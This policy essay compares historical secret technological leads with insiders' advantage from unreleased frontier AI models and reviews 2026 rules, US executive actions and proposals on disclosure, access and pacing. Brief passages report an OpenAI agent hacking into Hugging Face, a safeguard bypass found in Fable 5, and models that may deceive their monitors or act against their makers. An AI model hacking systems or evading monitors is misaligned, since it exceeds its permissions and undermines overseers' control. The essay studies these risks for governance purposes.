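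It isn't publicly known how the Shadow Brokers got the tool, so careful targeting might not have kept it secret. But related NSA tools may have leaked because the NSA used them. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had a version of them by March 2016, perhaps after capturing them during an NSA attack.

The NSA lost a valuable tool, but hospitals and companies that had gained nothing from it suffered much of the damage. The agency's director has said it discloses 91% of the flaws it finds (Schneier, *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks*). That percentage is a poor measure of the danger, because one flaw among the other 9% can do more harm than hundreds of minor ones.

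### Two secret discoveries in cryptography

Older ciphers required two people to share a secret key before they could write to each other safely. Public-key encryption removes that requirement. In January 1970 James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, proved that this was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and sends out only the product, N. Anyone can then turn a message M into a coded message C:

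C = Mᴺ mod N

Here "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. Someone who knows the two primes can easily recover M, but this is extremely hard for anyone else if the primes are large enough. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, and in April 1977 three academics at MIT published RSA, which is nearly the same as Cocks's method. Ellis calls the differences superficial in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*.

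GCHQ gained almost nothing from being first to invent public-key encryption. The method needed a lot of computing power for the time, and the agency didn't see what it was for. Schneier explains in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that an army hands out keys through its chain of command, so its units seldom need to write securely to strangers, as businesses and private citizens do all the time. He notes elsewhere that the first military device to use public-key methods, a secure telephone, came only in the mid-1980s. GCHQ kept its role secret until 1997. Hannigan acknowledges that the agency "were not instinctively keen to share", and he credits the method's great impact to open research and the companies that built the internet.

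IBM's secret was more useful. Its researchers were designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher for banks and government offices, and by 1974 they knew of an attack now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encodes pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the difference changes. Comparing two messages *a* and *b* bit by bit (written ⊕) makes the unknown key *k* cancel out:

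(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

A cipher then scrambles the difference through a set of lookup tables. An ideal table would spread 32 pairs of inputs evenly over 16 possible output differences, two for each. In one of the DES tables, a certain input difference produces the same output difference for eight of the 32 pairs. An attacker who follows enough uneven patterns like this can work out the key. IBM's team allowed no pattern stronger than eight in 32 and arranged the tables so that an attacker had to get through many of them. Even the best published attack of this kind needed about 2⁴⁷ messages, all chosen by the attacker and encoded on the victim's machine.

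Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, explains that IBM kept the design rules for DES secret after talks with the NSA, because publishing them would have weakened America's advantage over other countries in cryptography. The secrecy led critics to suspect that the NSA had hidden a weakness in DES, although the rules made it stronger.

The method did not appear in the open literature until 1990. Biham and Shamir (1993), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, broke a weakened version of DES in two minutes on a personal computer and also attacked several other ciphers. The NSA could presumably have done the same to foreign ciphers for much of those 16 years, but it hasn't published what it did with the method.

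### Trading on a head start

From 2007 to July 2013 the news company Thomson Reuters sold early access to the University of Michigan's index of consumer sentiment. About a dozen high-speed trading firms each paid more than $6,000 a month to receive the index at 9:54:58, two seconds before other clients. Hu, Pan and Wang (2017), in *Early peek advantage?*, studied how futures on the S&P 500, a broad index of American shares, traded after the early release.

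In the first second of the two-second lead, trading jumped to 2,855 contracts from a normal 87. On days with bad news, the price fell by 0.104% in that second, and 89% of the fall came in the first 200 milliseconds. By 9:55:00, traders could no longer profit from the news. Most of the lead was therefore useless, because a dozen firms had the same lead and raced one another to trade.

The study's figures also put a rough ceiling on the profit. On bad-news days traders exchanged 4,639 contracts in the first second, each covering about $61,200 of shares. If the informed traders had sold every contract at the old price, they would have made:

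4,639 × $61,200 × 0.00104 ≈ $295,000

They must have made much less, since the price was already falling as they sold. *Rent Seeking by Low-Latency Traders* (Chordia, Green and Kottimukkalur, 2018) estimates the profit from very fast trading on economic news in the same futures at roughly $50,000 per announcement.

In *Tiered Information Disclosure*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2019) estimated that 26 fast-trading firms could have made up to $2.5 million on individual shares. They extrapolated from a profit of $41,637 on 118 companies to more than 7,000 companies. This probably overstates the total, because 97% of the profit came from 40 large companies, and few companies in the whole market are large. But the estimate also leaves out futures.

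The two studies also differ on whether anyone else lost money. Hu and colleagues argue that ordinary investors were safe if they stayed out of the two-second window. But investors had to know about the window to avoid it, and the arrangement got wide press coverage only in June 2013. Thomson Reuters suspended the arrangement within a month.

The Medallion fund is the opposite case, because a single firm kept its method private. The mathematician James Simons and his company, Renaissance Technologies, started the fund in 1988. Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 history, *The Man Who Solved the Market*, puts its average return at about 66% a year before fees through 2018. One of the fund's leaders told a colleague that its trades were right 50.75% of the time. If every bet were independent and for the same stake, a trader with that record would have a 52% chance of being ahead after 100 bets and a 93%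 chance after 10,000. A very small edge can therefore be very profitable if the holder can use it often enough.

Renaissance kept its edge partly by restricting access to its Medallion fund and its methods. It closed Medallion to new outside investors in 1993, later returned the remaining outsiders' money, and sued two researchers who left for a competitor. It also paid out profits so that the fund wouldn't grow too large for its methods. The funds it sold to outsiders did far worse. In 2020 Medallion reportedly gained 76% while the largest of those funds lost about a fifth, although the two used different strategies.

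Company directors and executives have a smaller edge. Jeng, Metrick and Zeckhauser found in 2003 that their legal purchases of their own companies' shares beat the expected return by more than 6% a year, with about half of the gain coming in the first month. Their sales showed no significant advantage, probably because people sell for many reasons, such as to buy a house. Illegal trades pay much better. Kenneth Ahern studied tips in insider-trading cases and found in 2017 that they earned average returns of 35% over 21 days, but he could include only people whom the authorities had caught.

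### What made leads last, and what made them pay

Whether a secret is kept seems to depend more on how many competing organisations have it than on how many people know it. Bletchley and its outstations employed about 9,000 people at their peak, and the public learned of their success only in 1974. Renaissance had a few hundred employees, who stood to lose a great deal of money if they talked. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, gave Soviet intelligence the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it.

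It also helped if the holder could use a secret without revealing it. IBM built its secret into a public cipher, and the secret stayed hidden for 16 years. Similarly, a fund's competitors can see its profits but not its methods. Dropping an atomic bomb on a city, by contrast, showed every government that one could be built. The atomic monopoly still lasted four years, because other countries needed uranium and reactors as well as the knowledge of how to build a bomb.

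GCHQ's lead ended quickly once academics took up the same problem. The NSA saw this danger and tried to slow academics down. In 1977 one of its employees wrote to a society of engineers, warning that publishing papers on cryptography might require government permission. The letter caused an uproar when the press traced it to the agency. The NSA then drafted a law that would have let a board hold back sensitive work for up to five years, but Congress didn't pass it. Researchers eventually agreed to a voluntary review, in which reviewers requested very few changes. A leader can try to lengthen its lead by holding outsiders back, and Anthropic's filter on frontier AI development has a similar effect, whatever its purpose.

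Long leads did not always bring an advantage. The most valuable ones, Enigma and Medallion, produced many small gains, and each holder already had an organisation that could use its lead. By contrast, American diplomats could only threaten to use the bomb, and GCHQ had no customer for its encryption method.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

All of these secrets had narrow uses. Bletchley's methods worked against Enigma but were no help in designing an aircraft, whereas an unreleased model can both look for software flaws and prove theorems. A developer is therefore much less likely than GCHQ to have a valuable technology and find no use for it.

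A developer can also use AI to extend its lead in AI. A few of the older cases had a weak form of this effect. The text of one decoded Enigma message helped Bletchley guess the wording of the next, and Medallion's profits paid for more data and researchers, but an atomic bomb didn't help physicists design a better one. A model that does AI research works directly on its successor, so the older cases may understate how long an AI lead could last. They can't show whether AI's contribution to its own development will outweigh the faster spread of AI techniques.

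Frontier AI developers rely on customers to help pay for chips, which gives them a reason to release their models. The NSA never had to sell EternalBlue to pay for its next tool, and Renaissance could drop its outside investors because its methods worked only on a limited amount of money. Each AI release also gives rivals something to study, and AI researchers can leave for a competitor far more easily than a wartime codebreaker could. These differences help explain why rivals caught up with o1 and Mythos Preview in months, while the older technological leads lasted for years.

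### The secrets that stayed secret

The historical record is biased toward short-lived secrets, because people can study only the secrets that came out. Suppose ten secret leads began in the same year, with five lasting five years and five lasting fifty. Thirty years later, a historian would know about only the five shorter ones and would put the average at five years, when the true average is 27.5.

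The bias makes leads look shorter than they are, but its effect on their apparent value is less clear. People who hold very profitable secrets have strong reason to stay silent, while worthless secrets may also go unrecorded because nobody bothers to write about them. GCHQ's early work on public-key encryption is famous only because outsiders later made the same idea important.

Coppersmith told Biham and Shamir that IBM had known since 1974 about the attack on DES that they published. They report that when they asked him whether it was the strongest attack his team knew, he refused to say.

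## What can governments see and use before release?

A regulator can buy access to a model on general sale, but may not know that a model exists if a company uses it only internally. In January 2026 Kwon and Casper examined how four sets of rules deal with internal models: the EU's AI Act with its Code of Practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and a US Senate bill called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found three gaps that appear in some form in all four.

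### Three gaps in the rules

Some rules don't clearly cover internal use. The Senate bill would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and would ban companies that don't comply from deploying a model. But it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so a company that kept a very large model for its own research could ignore the request without triggering the ban. The California and New York laws require developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word.

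An assessment can also go out of date quickly, because an internal model can change every day. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a model in January, then spends February training it on company data and connecting it to new tools. By March the model may be able to do much more. The company decides which changes are large enough to report, so it reports none of them if it judges each one minor.

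Regulators also lack the information they need to ask for more. Under the Senate bill, a company could use a powerful model for years in breach of its duty to cooperate, and officials would probably find out only if an employee told them or the company released the model. New York will require large developers to register every two years, so officials will know who the developers are but not what models they have.

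### What developers must report

New York amended the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the act closer to California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers.

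| Law | In force | Main duty that could reveal internal use | How often | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Since August 2025 for general-purpose models | A general description of how the company manages risk; serious incidents | After material changes; when incidents happen | EU regulators |
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use; critical incidents | Every three months by default; within 15 days of an incident | Office of Emergency Services |
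| New York RAISE Act, as amended | From January 2027 | Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use; critical incidents | Every three months; within 72 hours of an incident | Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027 | Independent audit, which could cover internal use | Yearly from 2028 | Independent auditor |

California's reporting interval is three months unless the developer sets another schedule in writing, according to PolicyRisk. Even with reports every three months, the whole period in which staff use a model before its announcement could fall between two reports. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for only 42 days before the company announced it.

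The California and New York summaries are confidential, and they don't have to include the test results behind them. Neither law gives officials an independent way to check a summary. An auditor in Illinois might be able to do so, if the audit covers internal models.

The EU's rules depend more on interpretation. The AI Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service for its "own use", and Kwon and Casper think using a model to speed up commercial AI research should count. But the Code requires detailed reports on a model's abilities only when a company places it on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators mostly get a description of company policy. One passage in the Act's preamble, though, treats a model as on the market once its maker builds it into a system and puts that system into service. If regulators applied that passage to the Code, they could argue that many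 internal models need a detailed report too.

Incident reports can reveal an internal model, but only after something has gone wrong. In 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the state laws did not cover such incidents and that Congress had passed no law on them.

Employees may be the best source of earlier warnings. California protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report concerns, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in New York's law.

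### Washington's order of 2 June

Federal officials had already tested some models before release, with the companies' permission. By June 2026, Anthropic had worked with the US government on such tests for nearly two years. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, aimed to make the practice more regular (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

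Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and to work with officials to choose those partners. The order doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days of access, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

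Breaking Defense (2026) points out that developers can't opt out of the NSA's assessments and may never learn the results. However, the NSA can only test models it has, and the order gives it no new power to demand them. The 30-day period is also counted back from a planned release. Anthropic has no plans to release its internal Model 2, so the period wouldn't start, although the company could still provide the model voluntarily.

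### The letter of 12 June

Ten days later the government used a much stronger power when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic the letter that barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A US official confirmed this to Bloomberg (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Before that, Amazon's researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and the company's chief executive had told the Treasury Secretary, according to War on the Rocks.

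The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government did not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies a 2018 export law as the most likely legal basis. Under that law, the department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence. Officials had often used such letters to control chip sales to China, but using one to bar every foreigner in the world from a commercial AI model was new.

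The US government and Britain's AISI had both helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but this early access did not prevent the surprise. Anthropic later found that several weaker models could identify the software flaws described in Amazon's report, which suggests that the bypass revealed little about Fable's special abilities. The company still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time.

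On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore some access to Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026). DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that roughly 100 companies and federal agencies were approved. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed (Bove, 2026).

### The limits on GPT-5.6

By then the White House had also intervened at OpenAI, asking it to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave the model to about 20 organisations, which it did not name.

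Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the customer list. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, wrote that the government had to clear customers first. OpenAI's announcement described them more vaguely as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government".

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran further tests, and on 7 July OpenAI announced a general release for 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted a White House official as saying that "no such permission is required or granted", in response to a source's claim that the administration had approved the release. The official may have been right about the law, but OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as an order, because it had seen a competitor lose its best product overnight two weeks earlier.

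### The framework nobody can copy

The White House presented the voluntary framework to selected companies on 4 August. It did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Attendees could not scan or photograph the document, so companies have had to work largely from memory. One person told Axios that officials had in effect defined a covered model by telling companies that they would know one when they made it. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026) whether it would stop companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

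Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports a few leaked terms of the 30-day review. Developers or officials would have to store models in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who used them, and employees would have limited access. It isn't clear whether "employees" means the government's or the company's. Limiting the company's employees could temporarily shrink the insiders' advantage, but if the limits apply only to government employees, insiders could keep using the model as before.

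### What Britain and the EU can get

Britain's AISI tests frontier models before release under voluntary arrangements. The law firm Skadden considers these more institutionalised than the American framework (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*). AISI has had access to some of the strongest models, including an early version of Mythos Preview, but the US government can interrupt that access. The letter of 12 June, read literally, also applied to AISI's British staff.

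The AI Act gives the EU's AI Office legal powers that Britain lacks. The office can demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them and appoint independent experts to help, as *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains. The conditions for using these powers are public, while the NSA's threshold is classified. But RUSI adds that companies are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. The Code calls for companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" but doesn't define the term.

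European governments have less influence over who gets a model first. In early July the White House was restricting their access to frontier models even as several of them joined an American-led agreement on AI supply chains, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

### Stopping a sale is easier than seeing a model

The US government has the most power over a company when the company wants to sell something. It kept customers from using Fable 5 for 19 days and delayed GPT-5.6 for most customers by 13 days. Neither step required the company to stop using its own model, although the June letter did bar Anthropic's foreign employees from using it. Such delays can therefore widen the gap between insiders and the public. Adding a 30-day review to the 105-day lag for Mythos-class models would extend the lag to 135 days, though the increase could be much smaller if the company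 ran its own tests during the review.

Officials have some ways to encourage companies to show them models. Levi and colleagues warn that a developer that stays out of the voluntary framework may find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner. Fear of another export letter may matter more. These pressures are weaker when a company plans to use a model only internally than when it has a product to launch.

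Anthropic's promises after the June dispute have the same limit. The company said it would give officials more early access, before broad release, to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, along with staff to help test them. Because this access is tied to release, officials might learn a great deal about the next product and still know little about an internal research model. Anthropic will also presumably be the first to judge which models qualify.

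The order also does not specify what officials may do with a model during the 30 days. It calls for limits on use and disclosure, but any details are in the secret framework. The NSA has an interest in those limits, since it kept EternalBlue secret for its own use and could use a strong model to look for more software flaws. There is no public evidence that it has used early access this way.

### A second privileged group

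When officials help choose who gets a model early, they gain some of the power that critics feared company leaders would have. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes how the administration could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democrats. The administration could also hold back one company's model while letting a rival release its own, perhaps a rival the president's family had invested in.

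The Center is a liberal think tank that often criticises the president. Both examples are hypothetical, and the Center accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Its strongest objection is to the secrecy, because outsiders who can't see the criteria or the list of partners can't easily tell a security decision from a favour. The law professor Rozenshtein makes a similar complaint about the June letter, which he calls "standardless".

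Large AI companies may gain from the arrangement too. Only a handful attended when officials discussed the framework, and smaller developers fear that it will entrench the leaders, according to Fortune (2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the text published. Nvidia, which supports open models, did attend the August meetings. But the largest companies can use what they remember of the rules to prepare, while a start-up that wasn't invited can't prepare for rules it hasn't read.

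The order directs officials to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Anthropic's Project Glasswing began mostly with large technology companies, so a government list could reach organisations that a developer might overlook. Neither the government nor OpenAI has named the first 20 users of GPT-5.6, so outsiders can't yet check whether they include such organisations.

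## Should internal-only use be limited, or wider access guaranteed?

Both are probably justified, but for different purposes. Limits on internal use make most sense for AI research, where a company that has a model first can use it to extend its lead. Guaranteed access makes most sense for people who need a model to defend themselves or to check what its maker says about it. Both policies depend on outsiders knowing which models a company has.

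### Telling outsiders what exists

Charnock and colleagues want developers to report four kinds of information about the models that do privileged work for them:

- **Capabilities:** how a model relates to those on sale, how it scores on a few public tests of AI research skill, and how much of the company's internal computing goes to running it.
- **Usage:** what tasks it does, how long it runs without a person steering it, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
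- **Safety mitigations:** how the company monitors the model, and whether anyone has tried to train or prompt it to fool the monitors.
- **Governance:** which uses the company forbids, who has access, and what happens when the model misbehaves.

The public would get summaries, while regulators and auditors would get the details in confidence. Test scores would be due after every major update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. Reporting after each major update should catch short periods of internal use that quarterly reports alone can miss.

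Disclosure narrows the gap in knowledge but doesn't give anyone access to a better model. Its main drawback is competitive pressure, since a company that sees a rival moving computing power into internal research may feel it has to do the same. A detailed account of the monitoring could also help someone evade it. Charnock and colleagues think delays and redactions can deal with most of these problems.

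OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls for some of this reporting to become law. Developers would give CAISI measurements of their progress towards AI that improves itself. Outside assessors certified by CAISI would periodically check those measurements and examine highly capable internal deployments. The government would learn much more than it does now, but CAISI could only recommend changes to a model, not block its release. OpenAI also wants the federal law to replace state laws on the same risks, so states could no longer demand more.

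### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo argues for telling the public too. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he predicts that the first AI to match the best human experts at every cognitive task will stay secret for months. A few dozen people would judge whether it was safe. Company leaders and a few officials would then decide which of those people's warnings to take seriously.

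Kokotajlo expects even unscrupulous company leaders to tell the White House about the project. A president who first heard of it from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who was already involved would be more likely to call the whistleblower a traitor. Kokotajlo thinks such a small group would probably misjudge whether the AI was safe. If the group happened to be right, it would still have unprecedented power.

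Kokotajlo used to think that openness would make rivals race harder. He now believes they will race as hard as they can anyway, and that China will find out by spying. He points out that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

He suggests that companies publish their best internal test scores and a written case for why their work is safe, which employees could criticise in public without permission. Companies would also let at least 10,000 outside researchers query every model still in internal use, under heavy monitoring, while keeping the weights private. This would close much of the gap for researchers, but some dangerous people would learn sooner what is possible.

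The spying argument applies better to China than to American competitors, which have no intelligence service. A public table of internal scores could show those competitors what is possible, as the release of OpenAI's o1 did, but several months before a release. Kokotajlo is less confident in his proposals than in his case against secrecy.

### Sharing the model

Tom Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought want companies to share powerful capabilities with several independent stakeholders, so that no small group has exclusive access. Different branches of government, rival companies and outside auditors could then check one another. This directly addresses the danger of a coup and requires only a few recipients. But each recipient is another possible source of leaks or misuse, and recipients that all depend on the same president or investor are not very independent.

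In *Model access for third-parties*, Nardo suggests that giving outside safety researchers the same models as company staff might do more good than making their organisations ten times larger, because philanthropists could then spend billions of dollars on AI labour. The many possible recipients include evaluators, forecasters, grantmakers and university laboratories, though giving access to three to five of them might bring most of the benefit.

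One reply also warns the companies' own safety researchers that most of them will probably be outside the leading company when safety work matters most, since only one company can lead. Even at that company, leaders may restrict the best model to fewer and fewer people. The commenter thinks the extra risk is manageable if, for example, one outsider has access for every five employees who do. If everyone were equally likely to leak, that would raise the risk by about a fifth. However, a small institute may be easier to hack than an AI company, so the true increase could be larger.

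Trusted-access programmes already provide a limited form of wider access. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program loosen some safeguards for security organisations, but they don't give those organisations the unreleased models that company staff use. Each company also chooses who qualifies, and a vetted user can still misuse the model or lose a password.

Access is not guaranteed if a company can withdraw it at will. A guarantee would need published criteria, a deadline for decisions and somebody outside the company to hear appeals.

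### Making insiders wait

Another approach is to slow insiders down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposes legal "speed limits" to prevent AI from improving itself without human control. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve future ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait.

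AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a much longer wait, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The table applies each wait to the 105-day lag for Mythos-class models, counting from first internal use.

| Wait before use in AI research | Who could use the model for AI research first |
|---|---|
| None | Insiders, by 105 days |
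| 14 days | Insiders, by 91 days |
| 60 days | Insiders, by 45 days |
| 90 days | Insiders, by 15 days |
| Nine months | Customers, by about 169 days |

The last row assumes that the rule doesn't bind customers and that the company still releases the model on day 105. The rule wouldn't require that release, but the company would have more reason to make it, because it could no longer gain nine months of research by holding the model back.

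Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout. Both figures are medians from a very uncertain model, and the first assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

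The main drawback of a waiting period is slower research, including safety research unless the rule exempts it. An exemption would give companies a reason to label other work as safety research. Waiting periods also leave most other insider advantages in place. During the 90 days, an executive could still ask the model for help with a lawsuit, a takeover or a search for software flaws.

AI Futures Project also suggests limiting how much computing power insiders can use. A company might have to use 70% of its computing power to run models for customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving 5% for making models more capable. This would narrow the gap between how much AI insiders and outsiders can use for research. It would also slow useful progress. Companies could try to get round the limit, for example by paying a customer to generate training data and then buying the data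 back, so the proposal bans them from buying data generated by outside AI.

### Limits on training

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wants limits on the models themselves. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes basing these limits partly on pretraining loss, a measure of a base model's prediction error. Developers would agree not to cross a certain level until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, and would then set the next limit. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss on OpenAI's measure reaches about 0.68 to 0.70.

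Comparing companies is harder than it sounds because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 700. If one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their losses per token are:

- First model: 700 ÷ 1,000 = 0.70
- Second model: 700 ÷ 1,250 = 0.56

Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so measuring loss per token would make them seem closer to any shared limit than they are. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion if everyone used the same test text.

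Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised a more serious objection on 4 December. He said a limit on pretraining loss could stop the weaker of two models first, because that measure leaves out later training. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his reply, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability scale, against 149 for o3. Kaplan also worries that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their makers' intentions. He would also track finished models' overall ability, how well they evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

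Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, still favour the limits as a start. In the longer term, they mainly worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them. That would change the insiders' advantage more than end it. Outsiders could catch up with a model held at the limit, but the company could use its stock of unused methods to jump ahead again as soon as the limit rose or it decided to cheat.

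### Keeping the best models in-house

In November, the argument for safety began to conflict with the argument against concentrated power. The employees who spoke to Mills feared that their companies' newest models were too dangerous to release. Some people in the debate wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, while others wanted to stop training new ones. Internal-only use would protect the public from criminals using a very strong model, but it would give company leaders the exclusive access that Forethought and Kokotajlo fear.

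Anthropic's spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company's responsibility "covers how we use models ourselves, not only what we release". The record supports this. Mills reports that unreleased models were behind some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including the hack of Hugging Face. A model can deceive its monitors without being released, and inside the company it may also have access to its successor's training.

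The spokesperson also mentioned delaying the pretraining of a recent model to improve security, which Lotz (2026) also reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Lifland puts the delay at six weeks but estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continued. Lifland thinks this estimate is probably slightly low, but the delay is still better evidence of Anthropic's willingness to make a sacrifice than of a large effect on its lead.

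Some people see a compromise in which companies sell products made with a frontier model but not access to the model itself. For example, a drug company might get a list of promising molecules, or a bank might get a repaired program. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof illustrates this arrangement, since any mathematician can now use the proof, although only OpenAI can use the model to produce another.

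Selling limited services based on the model, while keeping the model itself internal, would spread many of the benefits and make the model harder to misuse or copy, but it would do very little to limit the company's power. Customers would become more dependent on the company. They could get only what it chose to sell, and it could enter their markets with a better tool than it let them use. Outside researchers would have even less chance to study the model.

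### One dangerous model, four choices

Suppose a company has a model that can break into most well-defended networks, and no rival has anything as good. The table compares four choices. Full release here means selling access through the company's own service, with safeguards, while keeping the weights private.

| Choice | Who gains power | Who could misuse the model | Risk of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
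| Full release | Anyone who can pay, though insiders keep unfiltered versions | Customers who get past the safeguards, and insiders | Competitors can copy its answers |
| Vetted access | The company and the partners it picks | Partners, insiders and anyone who takes over an account | More accounts to protect |
| Government-only access | The agencies that have it and the officials who direct them | Those agencies | A spy's main target, perhaps in two places |
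| No use by anyone | Nobody at first, then whichever developer catches up | Nobody, unless someone steals it | Stored weights remain a target until someone deletes them |

Full release reduces the insiders' advantage most, but it exposes people who can't defend themselves quickly. A regional hospital and a criminal gang could buy the model on the same day. The gang needs to find only one way into the hospital's systems, while the hospital may have nobody free to install patches.

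Government-only access would protect the hospital from the gang if the agency shared the flaws it found. The NSA's long use of EternalBlue is a reason to doubt that it always would. Company staff would also have to lose access, or the policy would only add the government to the insiders.

Banning all use of an unreleased model leaves existing software flaws in place, even though it sounds like the safest option. Within five months of Mythos Preview's announcement, OpenAI had a model that was better at hacking. If one company bans all use of its model and rivals don't, defenders lose their head start and gain nothing. A ban makes much more sense if every leading developer accepts the same limit, or if the company can't keep the model under control even during defensive work.

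For a model like Mythos Preview, vetted access for a limited period looks best. Defenders would get time to repair important software, and the end date would stop temporary partners from becoming a permanently privileged group. This arrangement would work better if the company didn't choose all the partners itself, and if somebody outside checked what its own staff did with the model during that period. The company could also scan software on behalf of organisations that don't qualify for access and send them the fixes, as Anthropic has done for open-source projects, but it would then know about even more flaws before anyone else.

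The end date should depend on safeguards and repairs as well as time elapsed. If the filters still fail or most of the serious flaws remain open after 90 days, releasing the model to keep a promise would be reckless. But an outsider should decide whether to extend the date, because the company and its partners benefit from an extension.

### What someone outside could check

Release is easy to verify because anyone can try to buy the model. Access for named partners is nearly as easy to verify if they are allowed to talk about it. Some evaluators keep their access private, and people replying to Nardo disagreed about whether they should. One argument for secrecy was that companies would otherwise get requests from everyone else, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether a promise of equal access has been kept.

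Outsiders can partly check published safety research. AI Futures Project wants companies to publish the code and results of their safety research because a regulator would struggle to tell it from work that makes models more capable. A company that labeled such work as safety research and published it would be giving it to its competitors.

Most of the other proposals need someone inside the company to check compliance. An auditor can compare records of computing use with the shares the company reports. Enforcing a waiting period takes more judgement, because the auditor has to read what a model has been doing and decide whether it counts as AI research. Limits on pretraining loss need a common test and a check for tricks. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model trained never to use the letter Z, which would get an infinitely bad score while remaining very capable.

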